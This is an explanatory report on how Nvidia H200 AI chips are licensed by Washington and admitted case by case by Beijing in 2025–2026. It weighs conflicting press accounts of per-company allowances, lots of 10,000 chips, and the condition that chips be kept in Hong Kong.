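# China's case-by-case import approvals for Nvidia H200 chips and the Hong Kong condition

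## What is the H200, and why does a Chinese buyer need permission from two governments?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips in mainland China, after the Chinese government spent months holding back chips that the United States had already licensed. Beijing reportedly wanted most of the chips covered by the companies' US licences to stay outside the mainland, and pointed the companies to Hong Kong.

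The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters, whose summary The Standard ran in Hong Kong, could not immediately verify the account. Most public knowledge of this trade comes from similar anonymous, unverified accounts. The American side is better documented because Washington published much of it in a rule and a presidential proclamation.

### The chip

The H200 is a processor that companies install by the thousand in data centres to build and run AI models. It is part of Nvidia's Hopper generation and first reached customers in 2024. It was the industry's standard chip for this work until Nvidia brought out its next generation, Blackwell, according to Hawkins and King's Bloomberg report of March 2026, *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. In early 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, placed it one generation behind Nvidia's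 most advanced chips. The US government kept its ban on direct exports of Blackwell chips to China when it allowed H200 sales there, as Quaggin (2026) noted in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, cutting its speed to fit earlier US limits. The H200 is more than six times as powerful, according to the MERICS paper *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. US export law scores chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The H20 has a TPP of roughly 2,400, so the ratio between the two scores is similar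 to the MERICS figure.

How much that gap matters depends on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Training builds a model from data. The chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, calculate how to change each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce that error, and update them. They repeat this for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for users without changing its parameters.

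Training a model takes far more memory than running it. To run a model, a chip has to hold its parameters, often at two bytes each, plus some working space for each conversation. In a common training set-up, the chips also hold a correction for every parameter, running averages of past corrections, and a second, more precise copy of the parameter, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes 140 gigabytes to run, plus working space, and about 1,120 gigabytes to train. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two can serve this model to users, while training it fills eight before any data is loaded.

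Links between chips also matter more for training than for inference. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange their corrections after each step before the next can begin, so a slow link delays the whole cluster. In inference, users' requests are independent, so an operator can send them to separate small groups of chips. Software matters more for training too. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, comes with well-tested tools for splitting up a training run and recovering when a chip fails mid-run. A developer who switches to another maker's chips has to rebuild much of that. Moving a finished model to those chips for inference takes less work, though it isn't trivial.

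The division isn't absolute. A model that writes text has to read its parameters from memory for every step of its answer, so inference often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The H20 remained useful because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed but left it fast memory and fast links. Still, Chinese-made chips can take over inference sooner than training, and Beijing's reported terms fit that order. In July 2026 Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), relaying the technology news site The Information, described a plan to admit H200s for training only and leave inference to Chinese processors.

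### Two permissions, in order

An H200 bound for a data centre in mainland China needs permission from two governments, starting with the US. Nvidia or a distributor applies for an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The applicant has to describe who will receive the chips and how that customer will guard them.

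The Chinese company then needs import approval from its own government. The company must state how many chips it wants and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, decides on each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

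A US licence lets Nvidia sell the H200 but doesn't oblige China to let it in, and Chinese approval doesn't help a buyer if the US hasn't licensed the chip. One government may approve far more chips than the other. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story citing two people, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval in early November 2026.

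H200 chips could be held in Hong Kong because the city, though part of China, runs its own customs, and goods that arrive there have not crossed the mainland customs border. US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so an H200 there needs US permission but does not yet need mainland permission.

### What Washington changed

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, saying they could help modernise China's military, and later tightened the restrictions. By 2025 the Trump administration had begun to negotiate over older models. Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) reports that the administration told Nvidia in July that it would license H20 sales. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from such sales, but the Chinese government then rejected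 the H20.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on his social network that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for 25%. He said that the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had responded favourably when told, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump had considered offering Blackwell but decided against it after several senior advisers objected, so Hawkins and King call the H200 "something of a compromise".

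Nvidia argued for the sale by saying that if Chinese developers keep using American chips, Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will not get the revenue and community of programmers it needs to compete abroad. Opponents replied that the chips would help China build and deploy better models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that every chip sold to China also means one fewer for American firms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declined to take a side, saying "this is the president's deal".

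The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into law within weeks, issuing a rule on January 13, 2026, that took effect two days later. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of the chips it covers. Officials had previously reviewed applications for these chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning that they refused them by default. They now review applications case by case, provided that the chip scores below 21,000 on the TPP scale and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. BIS can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

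There are a good many conditions. The exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale, and chip factories will not divert capacity from them;
- the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile or chemical and biological weapons uses;
- the buyer screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips over a network, and keeps the site physically secure;
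- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test a sample from every shipment, on US soil, before it leaves.

A further condition caps the total processing power of a given chip that can go to China and Macau. The cap is half of what the maker has shipped to US customers for use in the United States between the chip's launch and the application date. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, its Chinese buyers could receive up to 500,000 in total.

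The new policy also covers only exports "from the United States". Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, the chips have to travel from Taiwan to the United States and go through the laboratory there before they can qualify for export to China.

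### How the United States collects its 25%

The detour also lets Washington charge for the sale. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government could not bill Nvidia directly for each chip it sent to China, but it can tax imports. On January 14, 2026, the day after BIS issued its rule, Trump signed a proclamation that puts a 25% duty on certain advanced chips as they enter the country. The Federal Register published it as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

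Two provisions make the duty fall mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. The first exempts chips for use in American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies and several other domestic settings. The second rules out "drawback", the refund that an importer can normally claim on goods that it re-exports. The importer of a $100 million consignment therefore pays $25 million in duty and cannot reclaim it when the chips leave the country. The proclamation defines the taxed chips by their performance, but the White House fact sheet named the H200 and the MI325X, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

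The charge is legally a customs duty on the value of the goods at the American border, though press reports often call it a 25% share of Nvidia's revenue from China, which is close to how Trump described it. Reuters's sources described the route through the United States mainly as a way around the legal obstacle, but it made officials in Beijing worry that somebody might tamper with the chips on the way.

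### Who may buy

By mid-May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, three people told Reuters (*US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*, Daily Sabah). The sources named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, none of which had received a chip. Washington had also approved a handful of distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn, so buyers could order from Nvidia or through an intermediary. Lenovo confirmed its approval. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and the four named buyers did not respond.

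In July, Reuters found from documents and two sources that Washington had also cleared the server maker Maginfra and ZTE Kangxun Telecom, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, to buy H200s (The Standard, *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show*). There is no public list to check these names against. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a US House committee that month that his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

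### 75,000 chips or 100,000?

The secrecy matters most for the US-licensed allowance, the number of H200s that Washington lets one Chinese company buy. Press reports give two figures.

The lower figure, 75,000 chips per company, appeared first. In March 2026 Hawkins and King wrote that American officials had discussed it as a limit, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards it. Officials had already set an upper bound of one million chips for China as a whole, but a limit for each buyer would have been more restrictive, since a few very large companies had made most of the applications. Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately told Nvidia that they wanted more than 150,000 chips. In May, two of the people who spoke to Reuters about the approved buyers said the 75,000 limit was a term of the licences.

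Then in August the Financial Times put the allowance for ByteDance and Tencent at up to 100,000 each. The Next Web, in *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, noticed the mismatch with earlier reporting and found no source that documented a change. It treated the May figure as a repeat of Bloomberg's, but that figure probably has stronger support, because Reuters had its own sources, who were describing licences Washington had already granted.

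The public rule does not settle the matter because it sets no limit per company. Its only ceiling is half of American shipments, which applies to all Chinese buyers together. Any individual allowance must therefore be in the licences or in unpublished instructions to the officials who grant them. Washington may have raised the limit between May and August, or given the largest buyers more than the rest, or one of the newspapers may have the number wrong. Ten buyers at 100,000 each would come to the one million that officials had set for the whole country, which is suggestive, but by July there were probably more than ten buyers.

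The figure of 75,000 chips per company has the better support for May 2026. The Financial Times is the only source for August, so it is safest to treat the allowance as somewhere between 75,000 and 100,000. The 10,000 chips that Beijing let in for each company are 13% of the lower figure and 10% of the higher, so the choice of figure matters little to that share. It matters more to the number left over. If ByteDance and Tencent bought all that Washington allowed them, they would together have to place 130,000 chips outside the mainland under the lower figure, or 180,000 under the higher.

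## How did Beijing move from refusing the H200 to admitting small lots?

Chinese regulators began steering companies away from Nvidia chips months before Washington offered the H200. *China orders firms to stop buying Nvidia AI chip, FT Says* reports that they pressed companies to avoid the H20 over the summer of 2025. From about August, they in effect blocked its sale. They did this through private instructions to companies and later handled the H200 in much the same way.

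### Autumn 2025: private orders and checks at the ports

In mid-September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this workstation chip to stay within US export limits, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them. The Financial Times, citing three people, called the order stronger than the earlier guidance on the H20 (Ghosh and Bajwa, 2025, *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases*). The regulator did not respond to Reuters. Bloomberg reported the same order that day, citing its own sources, who asked for anonymity because the decision was not public (*China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025).

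The Financial Times first wrote that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips. It then removed the word, and Bloomberg corrected its summary, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), to match. The correction matters because banning everything Nvidia sells is a much bigger step than banning one chip that some large companies had already decided not to order. Three weeks later, the Financial Times again wrote, in *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, that the order covered "all Nvidia products". The narrower version has better support, since Bloomberg's sources also spoke of the RTX Pro 6000D. Neither version would have changed much for the H200, which US law still kept out of China.

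The October article was mainly about tighter customs checks. Chinese customs had previously done little to stop chip imports as long as importers paid the duties. Three people said teams of officers were now inspecting semiconductor shipments at major ports, in coordination with the internet regulator. The officers first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. One person said the checks had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones, and two said some officials were also reviewing companies' past import declarations. Reuters noted in *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports* that it could not verify any of this. If the account is right, customs officers were enforcing guidance that no agency had published.

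In November, a month before Washington agreed to license the H200, two sources told Reuters that the Chinese authorities had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that the order covered the H200 (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

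The sources did not identify the agency behind this guidance, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide. It could affect most Chinese data centres, since most have received some state money. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centre projects since 2021. One source said that a private company with state funding had already put a project in the north-west on hold before breaking ground.

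### December 2025: officials ask companies what they need

Trump's announcement on December 8 forced Beijing to decide what to do about a chip that Chinese companies could now hope to buy legally. The next day the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that regulators were discussing limited access (Chakravarty, 2025, *Beijing to Limit Use of Nvidia H200 Chips*). According to the same report, buyers would probably have to apply for approval and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs (Capital Brief, *Beijing to limit access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite export approval*).

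On December 10 officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked them to estimate their demand for the H200. The officials promised a decision soon, according to two people with direct knowledge who described the meetings to The Information. The NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the meetings, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. In public, the foreign ministry said only that China valued cooperation with the United States, Reuters reported in *Alibaba, ByeDance Eager for H200 Chips* (2025).

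One proposal at the meetings would have made companies buy a certain ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, two sources said in Reuters' *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*. The Information described a similar idea to cap each company's Nvidia hardware relative to its existing and planned purchases of domestic chips. Officials also considered barring the H200 from sensitive sectors such as finance and energy.

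Officials would pass on any such limits through "window guidance", Tom's Hardware wrote, as they had when they urged companies to avoid Nvidia earlier in the year. The term comes from central banking and means informal instructions from an authority to the firms it oversees. Window guidance doesn't have the force of law, but a company that needs the same officials' approval for its next project will usually follow it. Officials can also change it easily because there is no published text to amend.

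By the end of December the companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. At about $27,000 each, the orders would have been worth some $54 billion. The price was attractive because a module of eight H200s would cost about 1.5 million yuan, only 25% more than a module of the much weaker H20 had cost. The same H200 module cost more than 1.75 million yuan on the grey market.

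The two million figure is better evidence of what companies wanted than of what they had committed to pay for. They ordered before Beijing had approved any shipments. Nvidia later denied a report that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders, saying that it takes no payment for undelivered ones. The Financial Times gave a lower figure in January, reporting that Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from Chinese clients.

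### January 2026: a block at customs, then approval for 400,000 chips

Press accounts of Beijing's position changed almost weekly in January. On January 7 The Information reported that officials had asked some companies to pause their H200 orders, to prevent stockpiling before the government settled its terms. Quartz pointed out that the story relied on two people and did not name the companies or say how broad the guidance was. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, replied with a general statement about relying on China's own strengths and cooperating with other countries.

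Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that week that he did not expect a formal announcement from Beijing. Nvidia would treat purchase orders as the sign of approval, according to Reuters' *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*.

A day after the reported pause, Bloomberg's sources said China planned to approve some imports within the quarter for "select commercial use" (*China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter*, 2026). For security reasons, the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises would not get the chip. That left private companies as the main buyers. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

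The strictest instructions came the following week. On January 13, the day BIS issued its rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. Customs authorities also told customs agents that the chip was not permitted to enter China. Three people briefed on the customs order described it in Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. One source called the officials' wording "basically a ban for now, though this might change".

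The authorities gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to orders that companies had already placed, and neither customs nor the two ministries most involved responded to its questions. Officials did not define "necessary", though The Information reported that they would approve purchases for special cases such as research with universities. The Decoder suggested that they were probably being vague on purpose, to leave room to loosen the limits later. That is a reasonable guess, but no official or source is on record saying so.

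The block affected suppliers outside China within days. Two people told the Financial Times that makers of H200 parts had paused production. Reuters relayed their account in *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026) but could not verify it.

About two weeks after the customs order, four people told Reuters that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were queuing for later rounds. One of them said the approvals came during Huang's visit to China that week (*China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*). Two days later, two people told Reuters that the AI developer DeepSeek had also been approved (*China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*). The industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies' purchases, on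 conditions that the NDRC was still deciding. None of the three bodies commented.

Some of these apparent policy changes may come from the reporting, because each story relied on a few people who probably knew only part of what the government was discussing. A plan to allow "select commercial use" is compatible with an instruction to buy only when necessary, and both fit the limited access that the Financial Times had described in December. The customs order is harder to reconcile with these accounts because it apparently blocked the chip for all buyers. It is not clear whether customs withdrew the order when the ministries gave their approvals. Nothing was published, so importers could find out only by asking or by attempting a shipment.

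### Why the approvals produced no deliveries

The companies had permission to buy, but a fifth source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not turning them into orders. Officials were still writing the conditions, so the companies may have seen drafts. The only condition reported in any detail was the earlier proposal to tie each H200 to a quota of Chinese chips, and Reuters did not say that the NDRC had adopted it.

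Nvidia's account was consistent with this. Huang told reporters in Taipei on January 29 that Nvidia had not heard of any approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. TrendForce, a market research firm, wrote at about the same time that Nvidia had received no H200 orders from China. It presumably meant firm orders, since Reuters had reported orders for two million.

The American side was not ready either. Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in late February that Washington had granted a licence that month for "small amounts of H200 products to specific China-based customers". This statement, which is stronger evidence than most of the reporting on these chips, suggests that Nvidia could not have shipped in January even if Beijing had attached no conditions. MERICS also noted reports that additional security reviews had delayed exports. On February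 24 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Beijing approved 400,000 chips in January, or about 133,000 for each of the three companies. The US-licensed allowance was later reported as either 75,000 or 100,000 chips per company, which would have let the three buy a total of 225,000 or 300,000. Under those limits, at least 100,000 of the chips Beijing approved would have had no US licence.

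### Spring 2026: licences without deliveries

In early March the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). Less than two weeks later, on March 17, Huang said that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China", had received purchase orders and was restarting production. He told CNBC that the US and Chinese governments had both given clearance.

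The evidence for the Chinese half of that clearance is thin. One person told Reuters that Beijing had now licensed many buyers (*Chinese authorities approve Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales, source says*). But a source at a Chinese company did not know whether the government had given final approval, only that Nvidia had said the company could now place orders. In January Huang had said he would infer Beijing's decision from incoming orders. If Nvidia was inviting orders from customers who did not know the decision, those orders were weak evidence of it. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics".

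Five weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick contradicted Huang. He told a Senate hearing on April 22 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies, because their government had not let them buy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat who had asked Lutnick about exports at the hearing, noticed the conflict and wrote to him on May 5 to ask how many chips the department had licensed and how many had shipped. Coons's office published the letter with *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026).

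Both men could have been right when they spoke. Beijing may have approved purchases in March and then discouraged them. One source gave Reuters roughly that account in mid-May, when the buyers with US approval were still waiting for their chips. The source said that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of changes on the US side, but could not say what had changed. Alternatively, the March approvals may still have had unfinished conditions, like those in January, and Huang may have overstated their significance.

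A different source told Reuters that pressure was growing in Beijing to block the orders or vet them tightly. The source linked this to two regulations on supply chain security that the State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued. The regulations had started a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology. Unlike the instructions on the H200, they were public, and officials could cite them to refuse a purchase without publishing a rule about the chip.

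The stalemate lasted into July. On July 14 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to The Next Web. By then The Information had reported a new plan to admit limited numbers for China's largest AI companies, again without an announcement from Beijing. Trivium China (2026) said it would not consider the plan final until companies started paying for and receiving chips.

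## What terms did Beijing set in the summer of 2026, and how well are they documented?

Nearly everything known about Beijing's terms comes from two news reports that relied on unnamed sources. On July 8, 2026, The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, described a plan to let some of China's biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s. On August 18, the Financial Times, also citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their H200s.

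Together they describe five terms:

- the NDRC approves each order;
- the chips arrive in lots of about 10,000 per company;
- the total may stay below 200,000;
- companies use the H200 for training and prefer Chinese chips for inference;
- most of each company's US-licensed allowance stays outside the mainland.

### What officials have put on record

Neither report, as other outlets relay it, cites a Chinese law, regulation or notice. China's Foreign Trade Law does let the state restrict imports for reasons that include national security and building up a particular domestic industry, and it provides for the commerce ministry to publish lists of restricted goods. If the H200 were on such a list, a company could use the published text to contest a refusal. When the terms are unpublished, the company has no text to cite, and officials can treat two similar buyers differently.

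Chinese officials have said very little in public. After The Information's story appeared, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China had a consistent position on US chip exports and opposed the "weaponisation" of technology and trade, according to The Straits Times. He neither confirmed nor denied the plan. China's commerce ministry did not respond to Reuters, whose report The Standard ran as *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. The NDRC and the industry ministry also did not respond to Reuters in November.

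That month a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a Chinese university that had reportedly obtained several H200s. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and criticised Washington for overstretching national security (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). She discussed American controls but not China's own.

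In May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the H200 had earned nothing in China so far and that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed". In late August Nvidia confirmed that it had shipped its first H200s to China. But its $108 billion revenue forecast for the current quarter assumed no data-centre computing sales there, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Companies tend to forecast cautiously, but Nvidia would probably have included some sales if Beijing had given it or its customers a dependable schedule of approvals.

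### The July plan: fewer than 200,000 chips, for training

Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek about the plan in the weeks before The Information's report. It's unclear how firm a promise they made. Reuters wrote that the companies "may soon receive permission", while Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, wrote that they "will have permission". The Information wrote that China "plans to allow" the purchases, which is consistent with either.

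The next day, the South China Morning Post cited its own source, who said the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of the chip (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The plan therefore has up to three sources, or two if the same person spoke to both outlets. The figures and conditions come only from The Information.

Officials had not settled how many chips to approve. The Information reported that the total could be fewer than 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. They had presumably requested more than 400,000, which is also the number that Reuters' sources said Beijing had approved in January for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The two reports may describe the same chips. If so, they conflict, because The Information wrote in July that Beijing had not yet given companies permission to buy. Both reports could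 be right if Beijing granted approvals in January that never took effect because the conditions had not been settled.

It is also unclear which chips would count towards the 200,000. Trivium China treated the figure as a limit on imports, which would exclude chips running in Hong Kong. Reuters described it as the number of chips that Beijing would approve companies to buy, which could include chips kept outside mainland China. Under that broader reading, the US-licensed allowances of ByteDance and Tencent alone, 150,000 to 200,000 chips together, would take up most or all of the total.

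The Information also reported limits on what companies could do with the chips. Outlets that relayed its report agree that the H200s were for training but differ on inference. Trivium China wrote that companies would use Chinese processors for inference. Reuters, recalling the report in November, wrote that Beijing wanted them to "prioritise" Chinese processors. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, wrote that Chinese chips were to get priority, but under a subheading that described their use as mandatory.

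The difference would matter to a company with a busy service, because a training cluster often has spare time between runs. If Chinese chips only have priority, a company that runs short of them could use its H200s to serve users during those gaps. Under a strict training-only rule, it would have to leave the H200s idle.

Even a strict rule would have to define training. Developers now improve a model partly by having it produce many answers, scoring them and updating its parameters from the scores. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the computing in such a run. The published accounts do not explain how officials would classify this work, or how they would check how a company used the chips in its own data centre.

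The Information's sources also said the H200s could process public data but not sensitive data such as Chinese customers' information. Companies could train on text from the open web, but presumably not on users' private messages or viewing histories. That would constrain ByteDance and Tencent, which hold a great deal of both.

The August report is consistent with the training term but doesn't confirm that officials attached it to the approvals they gave ByteDance and Tencent. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that regulators were easing restrictions so that leading developers could keep training advanced models. The Financial Times also reported that Chinese companies were using more domestic chips for inference while most still relied on Nvidia for training, which explains why Beijing might want such a term.

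### The August report: NDRC approval and lots of 10,000

The Financial Times reported that purchases of H200 products would still need the NDRC's approval, even though Lenovo and other Nvidia partners, which build the chips into servers, had told Chinese customers the week before that they could resume orders. A single source described the partners' notice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*.

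The secondary reports describe that approval in slightly different ways. Goel calls it "separate approval", which could mean separate from the US licence or separate for each purchase. *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, from the Hong Kong finance site now財經, says only that purchases must pass the NDRC. Tom's Hardware says more specifically that every purchase needs case-by-case approval. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) says the same, but it cites Tom's Hardware for other facts and may have followed it here.

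The July report gives the case-by-case reading some independent support. According to 권's summary, each company had to wait for individual approval of its request. The NDRC therefore probably judges each order, though the evidence that purchases need its approval at all is stronger.

Two days after its first story, Tom's Hardware ran the headline *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A licence suggests a document that an importer could show to customs, but the articles relaying the Financial Times's reporting mention none. China's commerce ministry ordinarily handles import licensing. In January, the commerce and industry ministries approved H200 purchases while the NDRC worked on the conditions. The August accounts mention only the NDRC, so the two ministries may have dropped out of the process or may still have to agree.

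The best-supported number in the terms is about 10,000 chips per company. The Financial Times' two sources gave that figure for ByteDance and Tencent, and the newspaper expected a few other companies to receive similar shipments soon. Reuters could not verify this in August, but in November one of its sources said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months, according to AsiaOne.

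However, both reports describe what companies received, and neither describes a rule that sets 10,000 as the limit. The limit is a reasonable inference. Officials probably chose a standard lot, because several companies are unlikely to have all asked for the same small number, and ByteDance alone had been ready to order more than 200,000 chips in January.

A lot of 10,000 chips fills 1,250 standard eight-chip servers. If each of the ten or so buyers that Washington had approved by May received one lot, the total would be about 100,000 chips, half of The Information's upper figure. The July and August reports are therefore compatible, and the upper figure would allow each buyer almost a second lot. No source has said whether a company may apply for a second.

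### Does Beijing want, allow or require companies to use Hong Kong?

Outlets differ most over the wording of the Hong Kong condition. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, a Reuters summary of Financial Times reporting that ran in Deccan Chronicle, says Beijing "wants" the companies to keep the hardware outside mainland China to support domestic chipmakers. It also says regulators have told the companies they "can" ship the processors to Hong Kong and use them there.

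Other outlets working from the same article used stronger wording, including the American technology site Engadget in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026) and the mainland financial site 中财网 in *英伟达H200芯片小批量入华 字节腾讯各获万片* (2026).

| Outlet | On keeping chips outside the mainland | On using Hong Kong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deccan Chronicle, from Reuters | Beijing "wants" this | Companies "can" |
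| Goel | Beijing "wants" this for "most" chips | Companies "can" |
| now財經, in Chinese | Beijing hopes for this | Companies may |
| Tom's Hardware | Beijing "wants" this for "most" of the allowance | "Directing buyers toward" it in the text, "must stay" there in the headline |
| Engadget | Beijing "wants" this for "most" chips | Regulators "told the companies to ship" there |
| The Asia Business Daily | Beijing "requires" this for "most" chips | Regulators "allowed" it |
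| The Next Web | Beijing "instructed" companies to do this | Regulators are "letting" them |
| 中财网, in Chinese | Not stated separately | Required for some chips |

The softer wording is probably closer to the original. Reuters, Goel and the Hong Kong site all use it, in two languages, and the outlets that wrote "must", "requires" or "instructed" cite no source of their own for the stronger wording. The mainland site's text follows Reuters closely and even repeats the note that Reuters could not verify the report, so "required" most likely came from translation or editing.

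If Beijing has only stated a preference, a company can still ask to bring more than 10,000 chips into the mainland, and the NDRC can agree when Chinese chips fall short. The company would still have reason to follow the preference, because the officials who express it also decide on its next order.

Permission to use H200s in Hong Kong gives companies an additional option, and a company that declines it loses only the use of those chips. The permission also suggests that companies had not felt free to use H200s even outside the mainland without Beijing's agreement. That is plausible, since officials had told them in January not to buy the chip unless necessary, wherever they planned to use it. The wording doesn't make clear whether Beijing would accept another location, such as Singapore or Malaysia.

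A requirement could take several forms. A rule that companies keep the chips off the mainland would add little to the existing system, because a chip without import approval already cannot lawfully cross the mainland customs border. A duty to send chips to Hong Kong would be heavier, because companies would have to find space and electricity in a city short of both or give up that part of their US-licensed allowance. A rule that gave a company its mainland lot only if it also took chips in Hong Kong would be harsher still, but the relays don't describe any such link.

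The evidence is consistent with Beijing stating a preference for keeping most chips outside the mainland, enforcing it by withholding import approval, and permitting the use of Hong Kong. For buyers, this may differ little from an order. One of the Financial Times' sources called the situation a dilemma and said, as quoted by TechRepublic, "The hope is for the control to loosen up gradually". That person evidently saw the condition as a restriction that officials could relax without changing a law.

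### Did the first 20,000 chips reach the mainland?

The Next Web said in its headline that the H200 had reached Chinese buyers, "though maybe not mainland China", and its article described regulators letting companies send processors to Hong Kong "instead". It cited no source who said the 20,000 chips had gone there. Its doubt seems to come from the Hong Kong condition, because if Beijing wanted the hardware outside the mainland, the first deliveries might have gone to Hong Kong too.

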